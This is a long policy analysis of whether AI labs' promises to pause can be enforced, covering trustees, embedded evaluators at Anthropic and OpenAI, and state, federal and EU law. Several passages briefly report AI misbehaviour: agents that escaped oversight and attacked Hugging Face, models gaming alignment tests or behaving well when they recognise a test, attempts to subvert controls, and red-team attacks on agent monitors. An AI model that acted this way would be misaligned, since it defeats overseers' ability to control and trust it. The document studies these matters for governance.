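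Ben & Jerry's is the main evidence for Fried's view. Like Anthropic's trustees, its independent directors chose their own successors, but its parent, Unilever, could not easily remove them. After they refused to renew the Israeli licence in 2021, Unilever's stock fell 8% in the first week, and its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months. American states withdrew nearly $1 billion of pension money. Other problems may account for part of the fall in value, but the dispute was plainly expensive. The directors also got the opposite of what they wanted, because the licensee kept its rights permanently.

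Fried and Reiter blame the directors' security from removal. The possibility of being overridden might have made the directors more cautious, and a quieter compromise might have served their aim better. But they lost because of a different weakness: Unilever could hand the disputed business to somebody else. A lab could likewise transfer a model to a partner willing to continue. Anthropic's Trust has some protection that the Ben & Jerry's board apparently lacked in practice, because it must receive notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model. If the Trust's directors still had a majority, they could try to stop the transfer.

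Anthropic's trustees would probably face more pressure than this comparison suggests. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, which could absorb the loss and eventually spin off its whole ice cream business, but AI models are nearly all of Anthropic's business. At the offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, so a halt that reduced its value by a tenth would cost shareholders about $140 billion.

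## Can outside evaluators judge whether the condition is met?

Trustees or directors who want to stop a lab need evidence of danger, and most of that evidence comes from the managers they might have to overrule. Outside evaluators could be a second source. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab and see its unreleased models and records.

An outsider could measure what a model can do, check whether the lab followed its own policy, or declare that the lab must stop. Outsiders now measure capabilities at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Checks on whether the labs follow their policies are less developed. A third party reviews Anthropic's main procedures about once a year. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in September that embedded evaluators should also verify that a company keeps its safety commitments.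 OpenAI's new assessors test particular claims about its models and safeguards. No outside evaluator is known to have the power to make either company stop.

Even without that power, outsiders can find problems that a lab has missed. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026, one at each company, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

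### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees were working in its offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says it is meant to help evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

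*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, but METR may disclose the removal and whether the missing material mattered. The older terms were much weaker. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

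METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, under the newer terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions mean outsiders can read METR's overall verdict but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

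### When the reviewer disagrees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in limited circumstances, and even then the reviewer is not one of the people who must approve the report. Anthropic can therefore go ahead over the reviewer's objections.

One such disagreement became public in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, but the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

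METR still accepted the conclusion because evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes. This is how peer review should work, but it was an easy case because METR agreed about the risk despite objecting to the argument. Anthropic never had to choose between METR's judgement and its own plans.

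The next dispute was closer to a real trigger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has reached double its normal rate. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that an overall speed-up above two "seems plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

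Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. When the evidence is this close to the threshold, whoever words the conclusion decides whether the model has crossed it. METR could at least challenge the wording, because it had seen the private estimate. METR published its own view five days before Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. This may have influenced Anthropic's decision, though Anthropic cited its expectations of future models.

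### The assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), they are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

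Transluce is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They can ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

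METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. It may improve OpenAI's models without giving outsiders much of a check on the company.

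| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed models, records and questions |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some, and METR may disclose their effect | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, and Apollo and Transluce may explain their effect |
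| Money | METR takes none from AI companies but uses free access to their models | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Disputes | METR can tell the public about redactions | Transluce can appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Power to halt | None | None announced |

Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but points out that Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI instead presented the assessments as fulfilling the White House accord, in which several labs promised to work with independent evaluators.

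The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious gap in Transluce's terms. A lab's most dangerous model would normally still be internal when the lab had to decide whether to stop, so the public could not learn what Transluce had found in it.

OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to enforcing a promise in one respect, though, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and that committee can halt a release. The committee otherwise depends on managers for its evidence, so a direct report from outsiders partly fixes that weakness. Anthropic could do the same by sending METR's unredacted reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have little background in AI safety research.

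### What employees may tell them

An evaluator with access to a lab's offices and systems still has to know where to look, and employees can point to records that the evaluator would not think to request. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

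*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports a very different account from the researchers. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

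OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three dismissed researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, and working with an evaluator does not entitle staff to share everything. But the effect on other employees may be similar either way. An employee who finds a worrying result is now safer saying less, because three specialists lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information, at least one of them apparently over his dealings with an evaluator. The three wrote that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

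The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November restrict this channel further. As Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from offhand remarks that turn out to be wrong, but it also means an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

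OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a list of what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission, and by promising not to discipline them for honest mistakes when they stay within it. Evaluators could also insist on private interviews with a random sample of staff, so that nobody attracts suspicion by talking to them.

### Why triggers are hard to measure

Even if evaluators had full access and employees were frank, models' abilities would still be hard to measure. Tests stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them, as happened with Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Harder tests take time to design, and a test that needs months of skilled human work as a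 baseline may be out of date by the time it is ready.

It is even harder to measure whether a model would misuse its abilities. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for this. Cotra points out that a model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game such tests. Companies' claims about these risks are also too vague to verify or disprove. If Cotra is right, sending in auditors is a little premature, because they need a definite claim and an agreed way to test it.

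A failure to find danger is therefore weak evidence of safety. Take a hypothetical group of 100 models, 30 of which have some dangerous tendency, and a test that detects it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The test clears 12 dangerous models along with the 70 harmless ones, so about 15% of the cleared models are dangerous, half the original rate. Now suppose that many models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it detects only 20% of the dangerous ones. It clears 94 models, 24 of them dangerous, and the rate falls only from 30% to about 26%. A clean result means little unless the evaluator knows how often the test would miss the problem, and nobody has a reliable figure for this when the misbehaviour is rare and deliberate.

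Embedded evaluators have a better chance of judging whether the condition is met because they can watch models during training and everyday use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. But such observation is becoming less dependable. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that published it, reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

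A promise to stop should specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. If a lab must stop only once an evaluator shows that a model is dangerous, poor tests make it easier for the lab to continue. The lab could instead promise to treat a threshold as crossed unless the evaluator can rule it out with a stated level of confidence. An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 would then count as a crossing. This rule would cause more false alarms, and as tests get worse it might eventually stop almost everything. It would be easier to accept if an unclear result led to a delay of a few weeks for further tests, and only a clear finding of danger led to a longer halt.

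### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In the United States, examiners work inside the largest banks for most of the year, reading internal records and questioning managers. The daily work of METR's staff at Anthropic is similar.

Bank examiners and METR differ in what can happen after they find a problem. The law gives bank examiners their access, so a bank cannot send them away. Their agency can order the bank to end an unsafe practice, fine it, or remove its executives. METR has an agreement with Anthropic and the right to publish. SE Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR lacks the staff and independence to be a meaningful check.

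The criticism about authority is right, but the one about independence is only partly right. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. But it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. It was also willing to say publicly that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion. METR's dependence on companies for access may be a bigger problem than these social ties. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had shaped its process, which included a "silent exit option", apparently a way for a company to withdraw without publicity.

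Legal power does not guarantee that supervisors will act in time. Federal Reserve examiners identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they did not force the bank to fix them soon enough. The examiners had well-established measures of capital and liquidity, while AI evaluators have no comparably established measures. METR has one advantage in that it can warn the public, whereas bank examiners' findings usually stay confidential.

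Ignoring a public warning does more damage to a lab's reputation than ignoring a private one, and publicity makes it harder for the lab to deny that a trigger has occurred, but it does not oblige the lab to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. Bills in Congress would put government evaluators inside labs, but a lab could give evaluators more influence without waiting for a law. It could agree that an adverse finding automatically delays training or release for 30 days, unless Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's safety committee votes to lift the delay and publishes its reasons.

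### Who should choose the evaluators

The labs currently choose the organisations that assess them. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who enter its offices, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody asks them to be. A lab that disliked METR's conclusions could look for a more lenient evaluator next time.

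When Anthropic hired Accenture to evaluate it, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Pooled funding would remove the direct payment, but it would not stop a lab from picking a friendly evaluator, so the fund's manager would also have to assign evaluators to labs.

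Pollution auditing provides good evidence that outside evaluation can work. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

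AI labs differ from those factories in ways that weaken the lesson. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. There are also few qualified evaluators, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so random assignment might often give a lab the evaluator it would have chosen anyway. If a government agency assigned the evaluators, labs might also fear political interference or leaks of their research.

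Cotra suggests another defence against lenient evaluators: publishing as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge their work. This would be the better solution if labs allowed it, because it would expose incompetence as well as bias. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment, and OpenAI won't let Transluce publish results on internal-only models. The more a lab keeps secret, the more outsiders have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, and the stronger the case for letting someone other than the lab choose the evaluator. The lab could still reject individuals on security grounds, as long as it had to explain each rejection to the body that assigned them.

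## What law can hold a lab to its word?

An outside evaluator can warn the public about a model, but only a law or a contract can oblige a lab to act on the warning. Most of the law that might help predates the labs' promises and serves other purposes, such as protecting stockholders from careless directors or customers from false advertising. It is better suited to punishing false statements than to making a company stop.

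| Legal route | Who can bring a case | What they must show | What a court can order | Could it compel a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware public benefit law | Stockholders with a large enough stake | The directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or decided something no sensible person would approve | An injunction or damages | In theory, but very rarely |
| Consumer protection | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and, in California, people who lost money | A claim likely to mislead the public | Injunctions, refunds and penalties | Only if stopping is needed to cure the deception |
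| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors | Mainly damages and penalties | No |
| Contract | The parties, and outsiders whom the contract is meant to benefit | A binding promise and a breach | Damages, or sometimes an order to perform | Yes, if the contract requires one |

### Public benefit law

Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires their directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests, the company's stated public benefit, and the interests of people the company materially affects. But this requirement creates no duty to those people, so members of the public cannot sue to enforce it. Stockholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares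 worth at least $2 million, if that is less.

The threshold for suing falls when a lab goes public. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's stake implied a value of about $500 billion for the company, so a suit would have required $10 billion of stock. At Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share, a suit would require about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, which a charity or a few early employees could easily own.

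Winning such a case is much harder. A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is "both informed and disinterested" and some person of sound judgement would approve it. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this test to MPower, a company that lends to international students. Two lenders had offered MPower $20 million in urgent financing on terms that would raise their holding from about 25% of its stock to nearly 85%. Investors with nearly 30% of the common stock sued the directors who approved the deal, and the court dismissed their case before trial. The investors had complained only that the directors should have searched harder for a better offer, which concerned stockholders' money and neither of the other two interests that directors must balance.

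A stockholder who challenged a lab's refusal to pause would therefore need evidence that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the danger, perhaps by never asking for an evaluator's report. If the directors had read the report, discussed it and voted to continue, the challenge would probably fail. Owning shares does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest, even if a pause would cost them a lot of money.

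Cook noted that the MPower investors could have demanded the company's books and records before suing. That right may be more useful than the lawsuit, because board minutes could show what a lab's directors knew when they decided to continue.

The same test protects directors who choose to pause, so they cannot plausibly claim that the law forbids pausing. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have less freedom. As the law firm Cooley (2026) explains, they may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially.

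### False claims to customers and investors

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), which announced the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI, accuses the company of misleading the public as well as endangering it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's assurances concerned its practices at the time, so the state can check them against the company's records.

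A promise about the future is harder to challenge as false. If a lab sincerely announces that it will pause at some threshold, changing its mind later does not make the announcement false. A regulator would have to prove that the lab never meant to pause, or that it kept advertising the promise after deciding to drop it.

The FTC has sometimes gone further, as it did in 2004 when it acted against Gateway Learning. The company had promised not to share customers' personal details, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out details it had already collected. Those customers had handed over their data while the old promise was in force. A chatbot subscriber would struggle to identify anything comparable they gave up because a lab had promised to pause.

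In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (October 2026), Duball described reports that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. FTC settlements commonly bind a company for twenty years, so one could turn a voluntary safeguard into a lasting duty. But the company would have to accept those terms, or the FTC would have to win its case.

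California's lawsuit also relies on public nuisance law, which does not depend on what a company promised. It lets a court order a defendant to remove a danger to the public. A judge could use it to stop a dangerous kind of testing, so it is the closest thing in the case to a power to compel a pause. But the state would have to prove the danger, and a court might accept better safeguards instead of a halt.

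Investors gain more rights once a lab sells shares to the public. If its registration statement contains a materially false claim, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. For most later statements, they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts also treat many corporate principles as aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a securities claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the ethics code that the company promoted. The court reasoned that the company had not promised that everyone would obey the code.

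Securities law is most useful for deterring a lab from hiding that a trigger has occurred. Suppose Anthropic had concealed a trigger from its November investors, and the stock fell to a tenth below the offering price when they found out. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, so the loss on those shares would be about $9.4 billion. The threat of a claim that size gives a lab a strong reason to disclose. But once it has disclosed the trigger, it can continue its work without deceiving anyone, and investors who profit from that decision have no loss to recover.

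### When a promise becomes a contract

A policy on a lab's website is usually not a contract, because nobody has given the lab anything in exchange for it. A court may still enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. For example, a researcher might have turned down a better-paid job because a lab promised to pause. But the court would probably only award the researcher money. If the policy allows amendments, it is also harder to argue that anyone could rely on it staying the same.

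A government agency or large customer could write a promise to pause into a purchase contract. If the lab broke that promise and damages would be an inadequate remedy, a judge could order it to stop training. That order would be easier to supervise than an order to make a model safe. But most customers want better models sooner, so they have little reason to ask for such a clause. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is unusual because the other party is a public official.

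### The laws on safety frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have laws written specifically for frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also covers a similar law in Illinois.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 |
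| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and disclose serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures and report incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure models and report serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
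| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for certain safety staff | General state labour law | EU whistleblower directive |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers choose their own thresholds but must explain how they set them and how they apply safeguards. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

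Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The last change soon mattered, because SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

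The clearest public allegation of a breach is that OpenAI did not follow its own framework. In May 2026 OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog, found no such tiers in the reports on three later releases (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. If OpenAI did promise a tier for every model, that is a good objection, because SB 53 requires a lab to follow the framework it published under the law. OpenAI could be fined at most $3 million for three violations.

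California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53. Its attorney general was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), but built the November case on older laws that allow injunctions. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty when a lab ignores its own framework. The attorney general could try to get an injunction for an SB 53 violation through California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop business practices that violate other statutes. A judge might then order a lab to obey a pause rule that was still in its framework.

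SB 53's whistleblower rules could help expose a lab that ignored its own rule. A lab may not punish staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Staff who are punished can seek a court order and legal fees. The lab must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and removed contractors' protection entirely. Staff are protected only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the relevant authority. Reports to an embedded evaluator such as METR are not covered, so these rules would do little to reassure an employee worried by the dismissals at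 OpenAI.

New York's law closely resembles California's. According to Davis Polk, it mainly requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after an agreement with legislators that cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Department of Financial Services can make rules as well as enforce the law. This is the most promising difference from California's law, because the department might be able to specify what a framework must contain without waiting for another statute.

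The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whatever the developer's own policy requires. The European Commission can demand further safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Labs can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for that judgement, but the Commission's AI Office can examine those criteria. The Office's powers are weaker over a model that a lab keeps for internal use, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the market. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier lab under these rules.

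### Deleting a rule before it binds

A duty to follow a published framework does little good if the lab may change the framework first. Suppose a lab has promised to pause training if a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. In June, its researchers expect the next model to cross the threshold in July, with the safeguards still months away, and the lab deletes the rule. When the model crosses the threshold, the lab has not breached its duty, because its framework no longer requires a pause.

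SB 53 gives labs 30 days to publish changes, so outsiders might not learn of the deletion until 10 July. California could punish the lab if its published justification was false. The attorney general would have a case if, for example, the lab cited new research but internal messages showed that it wanted to protect a launch date. But the law would not make the lab stop, and the lab could lawfully admit that it dropped the rule because its competitors would not have paused. Anthropic gave much the same reason in February 2026.

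The older laws would not help much either. Stockholders could sue, but they would probably lose if the directors had studied the danger before approving the change. Regulators or investors would have a better case if the lab had kept advertising the rule after deciding to delete it. A customer could insist on the pause only if its contract had adopted the framework as it stood when the contract was signed. In Europe the lab would have to send the revised framework to the AI Office within five business days. The Commission could then act on the danger itself, though perhaps not before the model reached the market.

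The penalty for a false justification would be trivial. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, or about $55 million a day. At that rate, 26 minutes of revenue would cover SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. Even if a court counted every day of a continuing breach as a new violation, the fines would take less than 2% of OpenAI's revenue. The smallest company subject to the law's main duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could also pay the maximum from one day's sales. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be more serious, but for OpenAI it would be $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

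In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) offer the best defense of California's approach. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards. By that standard the law is useful even here, because it makes the deletion public. They also expect California to need stronger evaluation and incident reporting. Their argument supports SB 53 as a first step, but the law does not make a lab's promise to pause any more dependable.

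California could close much of the gap with a modest amendment that delays any weakening of a framework until 90 days after the lab publishes the change, and requires the lab to follow, throughout a model's development, the rules in force when its training began. The lab in the example could then delete its pause rule for later models but not for the one about to cross the threshold.

### Federal power to block a model

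Members of Congress had introduced three major AI proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in the publication Transformer, reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ in how much a lab must do before the government steps in.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to measure a model against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on labs by requiring approval before they release an advanced model, so they could not release one while the evidence remained unclear. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside labs and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.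 It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the most relevant to a promise to pause development. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.

Anthropic supports a government power of this kind. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, with penalties that rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations. In it, Amodei compares the system to aviation safety, where regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Penalties tied to revenue would fix the worst weakness of SB 53. But the proposal concerns deployment, while Anthropic's abandoned promise also covered training. A lab could obey such a law and keep developing a model it was not allowed to deploy.

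### Contracts a lab could sign now

A lab can make its promise enforceable without waiting for Congress. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding agreement to donate part of any extraordinarily large future profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. A company would sign while such profits were still remote and the promise cost it little, and could not easily withdraw once they arrived. A lab could likewise bind itself to a pause while the conditions that would trigger it are still remote.

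The comparison is limited because accountants can measure profits far more reliably than evaluators can measure danger. A contract to pause would need a trigger that an independent party could apply, such as a named evaluator failing to rule out a dangerous capability by a fixed date.

The lab could back the contract with a forfeitable bond, an updated form of Schelling's bet. It would place money or shares with an independent trustee and lose them if it continued after the trigger. Suppose a lab earns $55 million a day and a 90-day delay would cost it a quarter of its revenue for that period, or about $1.2 billion. If the lab saw a 50% chance of enforcement, the bond would have to exceed about $2.5 billion to outweigh the cost of stopping, leaving aside conscience and reputation. A company worth $1 trillion could afford that, which is 0.25% of its value. A long halt that threatened a tenth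 of the company's value would need a bond of $200 billion at the same odds. Bonds are therefore much better suited to short delays than to a promise to leave the industry.

Two details could ruin the arrangement. First, American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the loss it is meant to compensate, so lawyers would have to draft the payment as an agreed price for continuing or as a conditional gift. Second, whoever receives the money should not decide whether the lab must forfeit it, because a charity expecting $2.5 billion might be too quick to find a breach or, as Schelling warned, release the lab for a smaller sum.

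A lab could make a smaller commitment by promising that no change weakening its pause rule would take effect for six months. It would need to protect this notice period from amendment too. It could put both the pause rule and the notice period in its certificate of incorporation, which directors generally cannot change without a stockholder vote. Delaware law also allows a certificate to require public reports on a company's stated benefit and periodic certification by a third party. The stockholder vote would be a weaker safeguard in a company whose founders control it, because founders who wanted to avoid a pause could approve the change themselves.

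Giving an outsider the right to sue would protect the promise from those founders. The lab could sign a contract with a university or safety organisation and name a second body that can enforce it. The contract should forbid amendments without that body's consent, because the two parties can often change an agreement before an outside beneficiary has relied on it. It should also provide money for legal costs, since a small nonprofit could not otherwise afford to fight a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars in court. A contract with a university would mostly avoid the antitrust questions that a contract between rival labs would raise.

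### Would labs stop making promises?

The main objection is that labs can avoid liability by not making promises. SB 53 already gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. A lab that publishes a precise pause rule can be fined for ignoring it, while a lab that promises to "consider appropriate measures" can hardly violate its framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini and Nolan that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

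The timing of Anthropic's decision fits the objection. SB 53 made frameworks enforceable on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than eight weeks later. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic gave other reasons and the maximum fine is unlikely to have deterred it. Larger penalties might have a stronger effect. Amodei adds that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 could have created pointless work while missing the real risks, and a lab that had bound itself that early might have had to stop for a bad reason.

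Still, a promise that a lab would withdraw as soon as someone could enforce it gave little protection to the people relying on it. Losing such promises would do less harm than the objection implies, provided the law made labs put something in their place. Legislators could require every framework to name at least one finding that would make the lab pause, the person who would declare it and the minimum length of the pause. The lab would choose the finding and might pick something absurdly unlikely, but customers, employees and regulators could compare its answer with those of its rivals.

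## Does announcing an exit condition change what rivals do?

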